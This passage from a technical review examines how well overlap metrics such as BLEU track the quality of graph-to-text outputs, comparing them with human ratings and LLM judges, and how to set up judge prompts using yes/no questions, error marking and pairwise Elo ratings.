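Clinical reports show a similar gap. *Knowledge Graph Construction and Its Application in Automatic Radiology Report Generation* (2022) compared 170 generated descriptions of the pancreas with radiologists' own. The generated texts had a ROUGE-1 of 0.69 but a ROUGE-2 of 0.46 and a BLEU of 0.36, which suggests that many of the same words were arranged differently. A separate similarity score was 0.97, but that doesn't show that the descriptions were clinically correct, since faulty texts can also get high similarity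 scores. In an example from Song and colleagues, a text about magnesium oxide contained an altered chemical code and a made-up claim about harm to the body. It scored 92.2 out of 100 on BERTScore, which compares learned representations of words, while a correct text scored 94.6.

In some fields, a good text must also follow the expected format. *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* (2026) argues that a report can be factually complete and still depart from the way radiologists write. For radiologists, such a departure is a real fault, though a different one from a wrong finding. BLEU and ROUGE lower the score for both without indicating which occurred.

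Technical codes can inflate scores. The magnesium oxide graph contains long identifiers and phrases that have only one correct form. The prompted system copied nearly all of them and scored 41.4 BLEU, while two systems that left out or changed some scored 21.3 and 23.2. That ranking is correct. But Song and colleagues found that the prompted system's average English score was slightly higher on the new, harder test set than on WebNLG, and they call this gain spurious because copying long names word for word had inflated it.

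### House style

References from one dataset tend to share a house style, including a usual wording for each relation, a date format and a typical sentence length. A fine-tuned system trains on thousands of texts in that style and learns to reproduce it. A prompted system gets a few examples or none, so it often produces other wordings that are equally correct.

The results of Priyanka and colleagues on WebNLG 2017 fit this explanation. GPT-5-mini was 11% below the fine-tuned T5-large on BLEU, but only 4% below on ROUGE-L and about 2% below on METEOR and chrF++. The gap was by far the largest on BLEU, which depends most on exact phrasing. Nemotron-3-Ultra, another prompted system, was 3 BLEU points behind T5-large. But in the sample of 110 graphs that people checked, Nemotron-3-Ultra made faithfulness errors in 9 outputs and T5-large in 14. That difference could be chance, but it doesn't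 support the idea that T5-large's BLEU lead reflects better content.

The style of the references can also favour prompted systems. For their new test set, Song and colleagues had an LLM draft each English reference using their best prompting method, and a native speaker then corrected the drafts. One of the systems under test used the same prompting method, and for a graph about the airline Flybmi, its output matched the reference exactly, including "an airline accounting code of 480, a callsign of MIDLAND". Correcting a draft removes its errors but may leave its phrasing, so a comparison on these references gives the prompted system an advantage.

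### Style and quality in the GAP result

GAP, trained on WebNLG, scored 66.3 BLEU on that dataset. When Wang and colleagues ran the same trained system on LAGRANGE, its BLEU fell to 13.0, ROUGE-L and METEOR by about half, and CIDEr by 70%. They conclude that small fine-tuned models learn a dataset's stylistic patterns rather than a general way of turning graphs into text.

Much of the 53-point drop comes from the LAGRANGE dataset rather than from GAP. LLaMA 3.3-70B scored 18.8 on LAGRANGE, compared with 57.6 on WebNLG with fine-tuning and 51.4 without it, a loss of 33 to 39 points depending on which version is the right comparison. LAGRANGE lowers every system's score because it has only one reference per graph, and some references don't match their triples.

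The remaining drop of roughly 15 to 21 points is specific to GAP. GAP scored 6 points below LLaMA 3.3-70B on LAGRANGE, and the rest of the drop is the loss of the lead it had over LLaMA on WebNLG. That lead appears to have come from style, because LLM judges had already ranked GAP near the bottom on WebNLG. The 6-point deficit probably includes a loss of quality, since the judges ranked GAP last on LAGRANGE for fluency, omissions and unsupported additions. This division is approximate. LLaMA's texts may also have been worse on LAGRANGE, in which case part of the drop shared by both systems also reflects lower quality.

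Wang and colleagues trained a second copy of GAP on LAGRANGE and tested it on WebNLG, where it scored 23.3 BLEU, 43 points below the copy trained on WebNLG. The two copies have the same design and were scored against the same references. The judges preferred the WebNLG-trained copy by a margin equivalent to winning about 64% of direct comparisons, a smaller advantage than a near-tripling of BLEU would suggest.

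Nikiforovskaya and colleagues used human rankings to separate style from quality in Russian. They compared a fine-tuned model with LLaMA 3.1-8B, prompted with and without retrieved Wikipedia sentences. For each graph, three annotators picked the text closest to the data and the text farthest from it. The best text received 3 points, the middle one 1 and the worst 0. The table gives each system's share of the maximum score. Three equally good systems would each get 0.44.

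| Test set | BLEU, fine-tuned | BLEU, prompted | Human faithfulness, fine-tuned | Human faithfulness, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, familiar entities and relations | 53.7 | 32.2 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| New Wikidata graphs | 14.8 | 20.5 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

On familiar data, the fine-tuned model led by more than 21 BLEU points, but annotators only slightly preferred its texts. On the new graphs, it trailed by 6 points, and they strongly preferred the prompted system. Most of the fine-tuned model's lead was therefore probably a matter of style, and its decline on the new graphs was a real loss of faithfulness that BLEU understated relative to the first gap. The annotators ranked texts for only 50 graphs from each set, so the exact shares are uncertain. The new references were again edited from the prompted system's drafts, which could have raised its BLEU. The human rankings avoid this problem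 because the annotators compared the texts with the graph.

### Adding references

An extra reference helps if it happens to use the same wording as the output. Suppose the Murillo graph had a second reference, "Jared Murillo is a United States citizen whose dance style is ballroom dance." The correct output's BLEU would rise from 7.3 to 28.9. But the false sentence "Jared Murillo is a Canadian ballroom dancer" would also rise, from 34.6 to 50.0, because it could now match phrases from both references. The gap would narrow from 27 points to 21, but the false sentence would still score higher.

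New references can reduce the advantage of house style if their writers have not seen the existing ones. References written by the same crowdworkers under the same instructions help less.

### Normalising before scoring

Normalising means converting the output and the references to one format before comparing them. For the asteroid, changing 2013-11-04 to "4 November 2013" makes the output identical to the reference and raises its BLEU score from 54.4 to 100. The output with the wrong date still scores 73.5, so the correct output now ranks higher. The references need normalising too, since some contain raw dates. For example, a Welsh reference in WebNLG gives a date of death as 1776-02-18.

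Most outputs differ in more than one respect. The lowest-scoring Spanish output from the prompted system of Song and colleagues lists four statistics about Pakistan. It has all four values right, but it writes "0.38" where the reference has "0,38", capitalises the names of the indices and gives the facts in another order. Recomputing BLEU after each correction gives:

| Correction | BLEU |
|---|---|
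| None | 3.8 |
| Decimal points changed to commas | 4.6 |
| Capital letters ignored | 23.0 |
| Both | 27.1 |

The decimal points are the most visible difference, but the capitals lowered the score more because they broke up phrases such as "índice de desarrollo humano". After both corrections, the output still loses more than 70 points. The remaining differences are the order of the facts, the rewording and the choice between "Happy Planet" and "Planeta Feliz", which normalising numbers and capitals cannot remove.

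Matching names requires a list of accepted variants, and such lists are incomplete. Nikiforovskaya and colleagues found Russian names in Wikidata for only 12% to 56% of the entities and relations in their test sets, depending on the set. A rule that accepts any similar spelling might also accept errors, such as "Michael Reding", which one version of LLaDA wrote for the actor Michael Rooker. Similarly, a program that expands every 1977-01-01 into "1 January 1977" would produce a false statement when the date is only a placeholder.

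Normalisation also hides formatting that readers would dislike. If a published text should not contain raw dates, the evaluator can count them before converting them.

### Prompting for the expected format

Examples in the prompt can show a model the dataset's style. Priyanka and colleagues searched the training data for graphs similar to each test graph and put the matching graph-text pairs into the prompt. In trials with two models, scores rose with up to three examples and fell with more. GPT-5-mini with three examples scored 51.9 BLEU and 70.7 chrF++ on WebNLG 2017. An earlier study had reported 20.4 and 58.0 for GPT-3 without examples. The much larger gap in BLEU suggests that wording accounts for a good part of the difference, but the newer model is also more capable.

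In their Russian experiments, Nikiforovskaya and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the prompt. With randomly chosen English examples, BLEU on familiar WebNLG data was 16.9. Adding Russian names for entities raised it to 20.5. Russian examples with similar relations raised it to 30.8 without the names and 32.2 with them, so the examples contributed far more than the names. Some of this gain may come from better Russian, since the examples demonstrate grammar as well as style.

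The benefit depended on how closely the test references resembled the examples, which all came from WebNLG. The same prompt change left BLEU at 16.2 on a test set from another source, in which the entities and some of the relations were unfamiliar.

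## How far overlap scores track quality

A metric that penalizes correct sentences could still rank systems correctly if it lowered every system's score by about the same amount. Researchers got their first good chance to check this with the WebNLG shared tasks of 2017 and 2020, in which many teams generated texts for the same graphs.

### The shared tasks of 2017 and 2020

*Human vs Automatic Metrics* (Shimorina, 2018) compared human ratings with BLEU, METEOR and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into a reference. The study used the outputs of nine systems from the 2017 task for 223 graphs. Three crowdworkers rated each text on a three-point scale for grammaticality, fluency and semantic adequacy, meaning how well the text conveys the graph's content.

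For single texts, METEOR scores and human adequacy ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73, while the other pairs of metric and human rating ranged from 0.49 to 0.59. For whole systems, only this pair had a statistically significant correlation. With nine systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for multiple tests, so the lack of significance doesn't show that the other metrics ranked the systems badly.

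The 2020 evaluation covered 16 systems, including two baselines. Three people rated each system's text for each of 178 graphs. The organisers published correlations for single texts only, but their tables of average scores allow the same calculation for whole systems. All the figures below are Pearson correlations with human ratings.

| Metric | Coverage, single texts | Fluency, single texts | Coverage, systems | Fluency, systems |
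|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| METEOR | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| chrF++ | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

For single texts, BLEU's correlation of 0.27 with coverage ratings means it accounts for only about 7% of their variation (0.27 squared). Some of the remaining variation is noise, since three people rating the same text often disagree. For whole systems, all three metrics correlate strongly with fluency, but BLEU correlates much less with coverage.

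Four rule-based systems explain most of that weakness. One of them, the template-based system from the Université de Montréal, had a BLEU of 40.3 and a coverage rating of 95.2, while the neural system TGen had a BLEU of 50.9 and a coverage rating of 88.2. Without the four, the correlation between BLEU and coverage rises from 0.56 to 0.87. BLEU therefore tracked coverage fairly well among the neural systems, but it underrated rule-based systems that stated the facts in stiffer wording.

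Even the 0.87 depends heavily on four neural systems that were much worse than the rest. Among the other eight, the correlation is 0.48, which could be due to chance with so few systems. BLEU separated poor systems from good ones more reliably than it ordered the good ones.

WMT, an annual machine translation competition, provides a more extreme example in its 2020 BLEU scores for English-to-German translations. With one human translation as the reference, all 14 machine systems scored higher than a second human translation that had been paraphrased to avoid the usual wording, and nine scored higher than a third, ordinary human translation. With the paraphrased translation as the reference, both of the other human translations scored higher than every machine system.

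### Fine-tuned and prompted systems in 2026

Fine-tuned and prompted systems also differ in how closely they follow the wording of the references, so BLEU may misjudge them in the same way. The October 2026 benchmark by Priyanka and colleagues compares two fine-tuned systems with four prompted ones, and the table gives their results on WebNLG 2017. Two LLM judges each answer three yes-or-no questions about every output, and each judge's faithfulness score is the average share of questions that an output passes.

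| System | Type | BLEU | Faithfulness, DeepSeek | Faithfulness, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | Fine-tuned | 58.6 | 0.878 | 0.925 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Prompted | 55.5 | 0.952 | 0.983 |
| T5-Gemma2 | Fine-tuned | 55.4 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Prompted | 53.7 | 0.974 | 0.988 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | Prompted | 52.9 | 0.943 | 0.969 |
| GPT-5-mini | Prompted | 51.9 | 0.956 | 0.983 |

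T5-large leads GPT-5-mini by almost 7 BLEU points, but with DeepSeek as judge it trails on faithfulness (0.878 to 0.956) and coverage (0.956 to 0.992). Both judges gave the two fine-tuned systems the lowest scores on these two measures.

T5-large's BLEU lead over Gemma-4-31B also depends on the test set. T5-large led by almost 5 points on WebNLG 2017, but on WebNLG 2020 it scored 54.2 and Gemma scored 54.9, a difference within the margin of error. DeepSeek's faithfulness scores for the two systems barely changed between the test sets, at 0.970 for Gemma and 0.882 for T5-large on the 2020 set. On DART, T5-large again led in BLEU, by 4 points, but its faithfulness score was 0.12 lower than Gemma's.

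More elaborate reference-based metrics only partly remove the advantage of the fine-tuned system, T5-large. BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings, scores T5-large, Gemma-4-31B and Nemotron-3-Ultra almost identically on WebNLG 2017, at 0.820 to 0.821. PARENT, which compares the output with the graph as well as the references, still ranks T5-large first.

### Why the correlations with a judge are so low

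Priyanka and colleagues also correlated the scores of individual outputs, separately for each system. On WebNLG 2017, the reference-based metrics had Spearman correlations of 0.62 to 0.92 with one another, but only 0.06 to 0.36 with the DeepSeek faithfulness score. BLEURT correlated best with that score, mostly on the fine-tuned systems.

High agreement among reference-based metrics is weak evidence that they track quality. They all compare an output with the same references, so an unusual but correct wording can lower all their scores.

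The low correlations with the judge are also weaker evidence than they look, because the judge's near-perfect scores vary little. DeepSeek passed 90.8% of GPT-5-mini's outputs on all three questions, so those outputs tie for first place, but BLEU gives most of them different scores. A metric that separates tied outputs in this way would fall well short of a correlation of 1 even if it ranked every output with a flagged error below every output without one.

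The ceiling is easy to calculate. Suppose that the judge's scores divide the outputs into tied groups, and that group i makes up a share t_i of the total. For a metric that has no ties and never contradicts the judge's order, the Spearman correlation in a large sample is:

$$\rho_{max} = \sqrt{1 - \sum_i t_i^3}$$

For GPT-5-mini, the tied group at the top has a share of 0.908, and the other groups are too small to matter. The ceiling is therefore about √(1 − 0.908³), or 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.36 for Gemma-4-31B, 0.66 for T5-large and 0.74 for T5-Gemma2.

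A correlation of 0.36 on one of the fine-tuned systems would therefore be about half the maximum. A correlation of 0.06 is low even compared with Gemma's maximum, so ties can't explain all of the disagreement. False alarms by the judge would reduce the correlation further, even if the metric were perfect.

### When BLEU and a judge disagree

A low correlation or a reversed ranking shows that at least one of the two measures is wrong, but not which one. For example, GAP, the fine-tuned system that LLM judges ranked near the bottom, had a BLEU of 66.3 in tests by Wang and colleagues on WebNLG. Graph-LLaDA, a version of LLaDA with an added module that encodes the graph's structure, had 55.4. But the judge Qwen 3.6 preferred Graph-LLaDA in paired comparisons, which gave it an Elo rating of 1572 against 1424 for GAP. A difference of this size corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons.

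Graph-LLaDA had higher ratings than GAP for fluency, omissions and unsupported additions. Even the original LLaDA, which was not trained on WebNLG and had a BLEU of only 42.2, had a higher overall rating (1513) than GAP. But most of that lead came from fluency, and the two systems were nearly level on omissions.

Two people rated 50 Graph-LLaDA outputs and approved at least 90% of them on each criterion. No human raters compared GAP with the other systems, so these ratings don't show that GAP's outputs were worse.

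GAP's BLEU score of 66.3 is also open to question. It is 12 points above the best score in the 2020 shared task, although Wang and colleagues describe the same English test set of 1,779 graphs. Iarosh, Panchenko and Salnikov (2025), in *On Reducing Factual Hallucinations in Graph-to-Text Generation using Large Language Models*, measured only 24.0 for GAP on WebNLG 2020. Different scoring methods probably explain part of this gap, because Iarosh and colleagues also computed a lower score for P2, the winner of the 2020 task. They got 40.5 from its published outputs, while the organisers had reported 54.0. But GAP's 66.3 may also come from another version of the test set. If so, it is not directly comparable with Graph-LLaDA's score, which is 11 points lower, and there may be no real reversal.

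Human ratings do confirm a similar reversal elsewhere. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025) compares three systems on WebNLG: a fine-tuned BART model, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, and a rule-based program written by LLM agents. Six specialists in language processing checked the outputs for 100 graphs.

| System | BLEU | Outputs with major unsupported additions | Outputs with omissions |
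|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 43.5 | 40% | 25% |
| Rule-based program | 39.3 | 0% | 6% |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 70B | 36.2 | 5% | 6% |

BART had the highest BLEU score but by far the most errors. The specialists found fluency problems in about a fifth of each system's outputs, so BART's texts were no more fluent than the others. An LLM judge also rated BART worst on additions and omissions, so here its ratings matched the human evaluation better than BLEU did.

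BLEU was still of some use in this case. On graphs from unfamiliar categories, BART's score fell to 30.5, below the prompted model's 33.3 and the rule-based program's 36.2. The failure did not show in the overall average because BART scored well on familiar categories, but reporting the two groups separately would have revealed it.

In another case, human ratings are evidence against the graph-based score that disagreed with BLEU. Iarosh and colleagues scored outputs with AlignScore, a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another. GPT-4o, prompted with worked examples, scored 0.95 and P2 only 0.15, although P2 had the higher BLEU score (40.5 to 34.0). The researchers attributed P2's low AlignScore to factual errors and omissions, and found examples, including a text that called a film's composer its writer.

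But such errors can't have been common enough to justify a score of 0.15. In the 2020 human evaluation, which predates GPT-4o, P2 scored 94.4 out of 100 for coverage and 93.5 for getting subjects and objects right, about the same as the human-written references. The checker, or how the researchers applied it, is more likely at fault. A score based on the graph can therefore agree less with human judgments than BLEU does.

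For the benchmark by Priyanka and colleagues, human labels on 110 graphs support the judges' ranking for omissions, wrong names and contradictions, but not for unsupported additions, most of which the judges missed. So there is good evidence that BLEU can favour a fine-tuned system with worse content. It is much less certain how large the difference in quality is, or whether it holds for a particular pair of systems such as GAP and Graph-LLaDA.

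### What overlap scores are still good for

Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, found that a wide range of automatic metrics only weakly reflected human judgements of generated texts. Yet their results suggested that the metrics were reliable at the level of whole systems and could help developers find cases where a system performs poorly.

The 2020 shared task shows how well BLEU can detect a gross failure. The table compares three neural systems on categories inside and outside the training data.

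| System | BLEU, familiar | BLEU, unfamiliar | Human coverage, familiar | Human coverage, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bt5 | 61.1 | 44.0 | 94.5 | 93.5 |
| ORANGE-NLG | 59.3 | 23.3 | 92.6 | 72.9 |
| NILC | 56.2 | 16.2 | 94.4 | 72.2 |

ORANGE-NLG and NILC dropped 36 and 40 BLEU points and lost much of the content, while bt5 dropped 17 points with almost no loss of coverage. A drop of that size is a reason to read some outputs, but it doesn't establish that anything is wrong with them.

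Overlap metrics also suit regression tests, in which developers check whether a software change has made a working system worse. The references stay the same and the system's style usually changes little, so a sudden fall in the score is a useful sign of damage. If a change should not affect the output, any difference in the score indicates a bug. For other changes, developers need to allow for sampling error. On the 1,862 test graphs of WebNLG 2017, the 95% confidence interval for one system's BLEU is about ±1 point.

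A rise in BLEU is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that LLaDA, after fine-tuning, set where its sentences would end before filling in their content, which could leave too little or too much room for the facts. Delaying that step raised its BLEU from 44.3 to 53.7 in their main results, though a separate comparison of settings gives only 47.2. The judge's ratings showed no overall improvement. The Elo rating went from 1513 to 1489, a change within the margin of error, and the fluency rating fell. For Graph-LLaDA, a similar change to the decoding raised the Elo rating from 1412 to 1572. Developers relying on BLEU alone would have expected a clear improvement in both models.

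Part of the case for keeping overlap metrics is that they cost little and give repeatable results. They also don't depend on a commercial model that its owner may change or withdraw, so a team that keeps the references and scoring software can compare this year's system with one from five years ago.

Defenders can also object that many critics test BLEU on individual texts, which it was never meant to score. Shimorina quotes Reiter and Belz, who did not correlate such metrics with ratings of individual texts because the metrics "are not intended to be meaningful for individual sentences". This is a good answer to the low single-text correlations from 2020, but not to the BART result, in which the least faithful of three systems had the highest BLEU score over a whole test set.

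To catch missing content, a developer can add another quick check that needs no references. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2021) designed a metric that checks whether the graph's subjects and objects appear in the text, and used it to compare 25 models from the WebNLG shared tasks. Subjects and objects make up two-thirds of the input, so a missing name often reveals an omission. But such a check can't detect a reversed relation, because "Binignit is an ingredient of sweet potato" contains both correct names.

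## Setting up an LLM judge

Detecting a reversed relation requires comparing the sentence's meaning with the graph, which an LLM judge can do. Whoever sets up the judge has to decide what to show it, what to ask it and how to word the instructions. These choices determine which errors the evaluation can find and how precisely it can describe them.

### What to show the judge

The sentence "Binignit is a dessert from the Philippines" reads well, so a judge has to check the graph to see that no triple supports it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much judges depend on seeing the source, mostly using summaries and answers to questions. They gave three judges 1,100 human-labelled claims, with and without the source documents. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of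 correct claims left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge did worse without the source than the cheapest did with it, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much.

Evaluators who already have a reference for each graph may want to show the judge that too. On news summaries, this did harm:

| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged as errors |
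|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| News article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference | 0.618 | 70% |

The likely reason is that a reference is only one of many acceptable summaries, so the judge may flag a sentence that the article supports but the reference omits. The reference helped for questions with a single correct answer, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.919 by itself, compared with 0.852 for the source material.

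Graph-to-text generation falls between these cases. All correct texts for a graph should state the same facts, but references differ slightly from their graphs. One binignit reference calls sago and sweet potato "ingredients", so a judge that relied on it might flag "main ingredient" as an unsupported addition. For the Kittie triple, the judge might report "bassist" as missing. The evaluation would then penalise correct outputs for differing from the reference, as overlap metrics do. Kumar and colleagues tested combining source and reference on only one summarisation dataset with one judge, so the effect on graphs may be smaller, but giving the judge the graph alone is still safer.

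They also tested how much of the source a judge needs. In question answering, the three source sentences nearest each claim made up 11% of the source. With only those sentences, the judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. WebNLG graphs have at most seven triples, so selecting some of them would save little. With a much larger graph, an evaluator could check for unsupported additions by giving the judge only the triples about entities in the text. A check for omissions still needs every triple, because this selection could remove the ones the text leaves out.

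Giving the judge the wrong source is worse than giving it a partial one. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the source for a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 with the right source and 12.4 with none. It is therefore worth checking that graphs and outputs still match after sorting or filtering the files.

### One overall rating

*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) distinguishes absolute evaluation, which scores each text separately, from ranking, which compares texts. The simplest absolute method is to ask for one rating. Lango and Dušek used a "correct" or "incorrect" verdict while LLM agents were writing their rule-based generator. To be correct, a text had to state every fact, add nothing, get nothing wrong, and be fluent and free of repetition. A developer can use such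 a verdict to decide whether a program passes a test, but not to work out what to fix.

An output printed by Wang and colleagues shows the problem. The graph has four triples about the film *Super Capers*:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Super Capers | writer | Ray Griggs (director) |
| Ray Griggs (director) | birth year | 1974 |
| Super Capers | starring | Michael Rooker |
| Super Capers | starring | Tom Sizemore |

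Graph-LLaDA correctly named the writer and his birth year, but its second sentence was "It starred Michael Reding and Tom Sizemore." A judge could call this text incorrect or give it 4 out of 5. A text that left out the birth year could get the same rating.

Ratings also tend to cluster at the top of the scale. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, 192 of 298 responses received the maximum of 5, so the scores could not distinguish most of them from one another.

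Asking the judge to identify errors before rating a text can help. In *ErrEval* (2026), two versions of this method raised the average correlation with human scores by 12% and 13%, compared with a judge that reasoned step by step without identifying errors. The task was question generation, so the gain may differ for graph-to-text generation.

GPTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text, given the graph and an instruction, instead of using questions. When Priyanka and colleagues tried it, the correct sentence "Above the Veil was produced in print" scored −5.5, while the asam pedas text that omits a triple scored better, at −1.5. They found the method inconclusive.

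### Yes/no questions and coverage in BinEval

BinEval, which Cho and colleagues proposed in 2026, replaces the overall rating with yes/no questions. In the original method, an LLM first generates the questions from a description of the task. For WebNLG, Priyanka and colleagues wrote their own instead. The judge receives the graph, the output and three questions about faithfulness, each with an example of a violation:

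| Question | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| "Is every fact stated in the text supported by the input graph?" | The text says that the novel *A Loyal Character Dancer* is published in English, which the graph does not state. |
| "Are all entity names, attribute values, and numerical values reproduced correctly from the graph?" | The text calls the novel "The Loyal Character Dancers". |
| "Are all relations between entities expressed correctly without reversal or contradiction?" | The text makes the novel *A Severed Wasp* the author of Madeleine L'Engle, who wrote it. |

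For each question, the judge returns a true-or-false value and a short explanation. The instructions describe the format of the graph and tell the judge to consider only the current question. None of the examples comes from the test sets.

A separate prompt measures coverage. The judge receives the graph as a list and answers one question for every triple: "Does the text describe the information present in this triple?" The two scores for an output are:

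$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{questions answered yes}}{3}, \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{triples described}}{\text{triples in the graph}}$$

A strict judge would answer as follows for the *Super Capers* text:

| Check | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All facts supported | No | The graph does not say that Michael Reding was in the film |
| Names and values correct | No | "Rooker" has become "Reding" |
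| Relations correct | Yes | The writer and the cast have the right roles |
| Triple: writer | Yes | The text names Ray Griggs |
| Triple: birth year | Yes | The text gives 1974 |
| Triple: starring Michael Rooker | No | The text does not name Rooker |
| Triple: starring Tom Sizemore | Yes | The text names Sizemore |

The text scores 1/3 for faithfulness and 3/4 for coverage. Another judge might count the wrong name only under the second question, giving a faithfulness score of 2/3, or might also fail the text on the third question, giving a score of 0. The faithfulness score therefore depends partly on how many questions the judge counts the same mistake under.

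On WebNLG 2017, DeepSeek found at least one faithfulness failure in about 326 of T5-large's outputs, and 146 of those failed all three questions. Some of the 146 probably contained several errors, while others may have had one error that was counted three times. Reporting the share of outputs that fail any question alongside the average score avoids this ambiguity.

An average coverage score can also make omissions look rarer than they are. T5-large had an average coverage of 0.956, but according to the same judge, about 14% of its outputs lacked at least one triple. The share was 1% for graphs with one triple and 34% for graphs with five. Results for each graph size are therefore more useful than the average to someone who plans to generate text from larger graphs.

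### Marking the errors in the text

A judge can also mark the wrong words in a text and label each error. Kasner and Dušek used this method in 2024 with QUINTD, a tool that downloads structured data, such as weather forecasts, phone specifications and ice hockey results, from public sources. These data have no reference texts, so overlap metrics cannot score the texts generated from them.

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, adopted the method. Their prompt includes an example about the actor Aditi Bhagwat. The data give only her occupation, television actor, and her date of birth, 18 January 1981. The text changes the year to 1991, says she "used to be a popular Indian television actor", and ends with a remark about the data. The example marks five errors:

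| Marked words | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Incorrect fact | The data give 1981 |
| used to be | Misleading | Suggests that she is no longer alive |
| popular | Not checkable | The data do not mention popularity |
| Indian | Not checkable | The data do not mention nationality |
| The data comes from a knowledge graph. | Other | The remark is superfluous |

The label "Not checkable" corresponds to an unsupported addition. "Incorrect fact" covers wrong names, reversed relations and contradictions, so distinguishing them requires more labels. In the *Super Capers* text, the judge would mark "Michael Reding" once, so the mistake would not count under several questions.

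Song and colleagues score a system by its average number of errors per output. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.12 errors per description of a Wikidata entity and 0.76 per weather forecast. The weather inputs were about 27 times as long, and a longer text has more room for errors, so the two figures are a poor guide to how often any single statement was wrong. The count also depends on how the judge divides the text, since it could mark "popular Indian" as one error instead of two. The share of outputs with at least one error depends less on how the judge divides the text.

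The prompt tells the judge to ignore omissions, because a good weather summary leaves out most of the data. A system could then improve its score by writing less. To check for this, Song and colleagues measured coverage separately and found that their best small models covered more of the input than the untrained and WebNLG-trained models of the same size. For WebNLG, where the text should express every triple, error marking also needs a coverage check such as BinEval's.

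### Choosing between two outputs

In pairwise evaluation, the judge sees two texts for the same graph and picks the better one. For the *Super Capers* graph, LLaDA without fine-tuning produced "Ray Griggs directed Super Capers, starring Michael Rooker and Tom Sizemore." This text gets both actors right but omits the birth year and calls Griggs the director, while the graph lists him as the writer. The judge should therefore prefer Graph-LLaDA's text on omissions. It could reasonably declare a tie on unsupported content, since each text contains one false statement.

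Wang and colleagues had two judges choose between pairs of texts separately on fluency, unsupported content and omissions. Judges often favour whichever text comes first, so they saw each pair in both orders. If the answers for the two orders disagreed, the result was a tie.

The researchers then converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result for system A, where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

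$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After each comparison, the rating moves towards the actual result S:

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

The constant K controls the size of the change, and 32 is a common choice. In the WebNLG results, Graph-LLaDA has a rating of 1572 and GAP has 1424, so Graph-LLaDA's expected result against GAP is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.37)), or 0.70. If Graph-LLaDA wins, it gains 32 × 0.30, or about 10 points, and GAP loses the same number, so the ratings become 1582 and 1414. If Graph-LLaDA loses, its rating changes more, falling by about 22 points, because the result was less expected. A tie lowers its rating by about 6 points.

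The order of the comparisons affects the final ratings. If two systems start at 1500 and each wins once, the one that wins second finishes 3 points ahead. Wang and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging over 1,000 random orders.

Elo ratings are relative, so they might not change if every system made half as many errors. An average over several criteria can also hide large differences. On WebNLG, LLaDA's average rating was 1513 both before and after ordinary fine-tuning, but its fluency rating fell from 1594 to 1451 and its rating for omissions rose from 1443 to 1554.

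Pairwise evaluation also needs many more judgements than scoring each output separately. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so comparing every pair on 1,000 graphs in both orders takes 72,000 judgements, while separate scoring takes 9,000. A tenth system would add 18,000 pairwise judgements but only 1,000 separate ones.

### What each format can diagnose

| Format | Omissions | Other content errors | Result for a system |
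|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Not separated from other faults | Not separated from other faults | Average rating |
| Yes/no questions | Only if a question covers them | Type of error, with details in the explanation | Share of outputs that fail each question |
| One check per triple | Which triple is missing | Some wrongly stated facts, but no additions | Share of triples expressed |
| Error marking | None, under the QUINTD instructions | Location, type and reason | Errors per output |
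| Pairwise choice | Which text omits less | Which text has fewer errors | Rating relative to the other systems |

Developers improving a system learn the most from a judge that both checks each triple and marks errors. They can group missing triples by relation and discover, for example, that the system regularly drops birth years. They can also sort the marked errors into wrong names, wrong dates and additions. Yes/no questions give less detail but are easier to turn into error rates, which matter to someone deciding whether a system is good enough to use.

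Pairwise choices are most useful when nearly every text is acceptable. The BinEval fluency scores that Priyanka and colleagues report for WebNLG 2017 range only from 0.938 to 0.972 with DeepSeek as judge. They drew no conclusion from these scores because the two judges differed more than the systems did. In Wang and colleagues' pairwise comparisons, fluency ratings on WebNLG ranged from 1371 to 1679, so the top system would be expected to beat the bottom one about 85% of the time. The two studies used different systems and judges, so comparing their results does not directly test the two formats. Even a consistent preference may not matter to readers if both texts are clear.

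### Writing the instructions

The prompt for an LLM judge needs to specify which differences to accept. Song and colleagues' prompt allows rounded values, abbreviations, and small differences in spelling or accents if the name clearly refers to the same entity. These allowances are sensible for weather summaries but may be too loose for technical data. A text could reasonably give an aerodrome's elevation of 83.2104 metres as "about 83 metres", but changing one character of a chemical identifier produces a different code.

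Concrete cases are clearer than a general request to be lenient. A prompt for WebNLG might include these:

| Item in the graph | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| 2013-11-04 | 4 November 2013 | 5 November 2013 |
| United States | USA | United Kingdom |
| Michael Rooker | Rooker, after the full name | Michael Reding |
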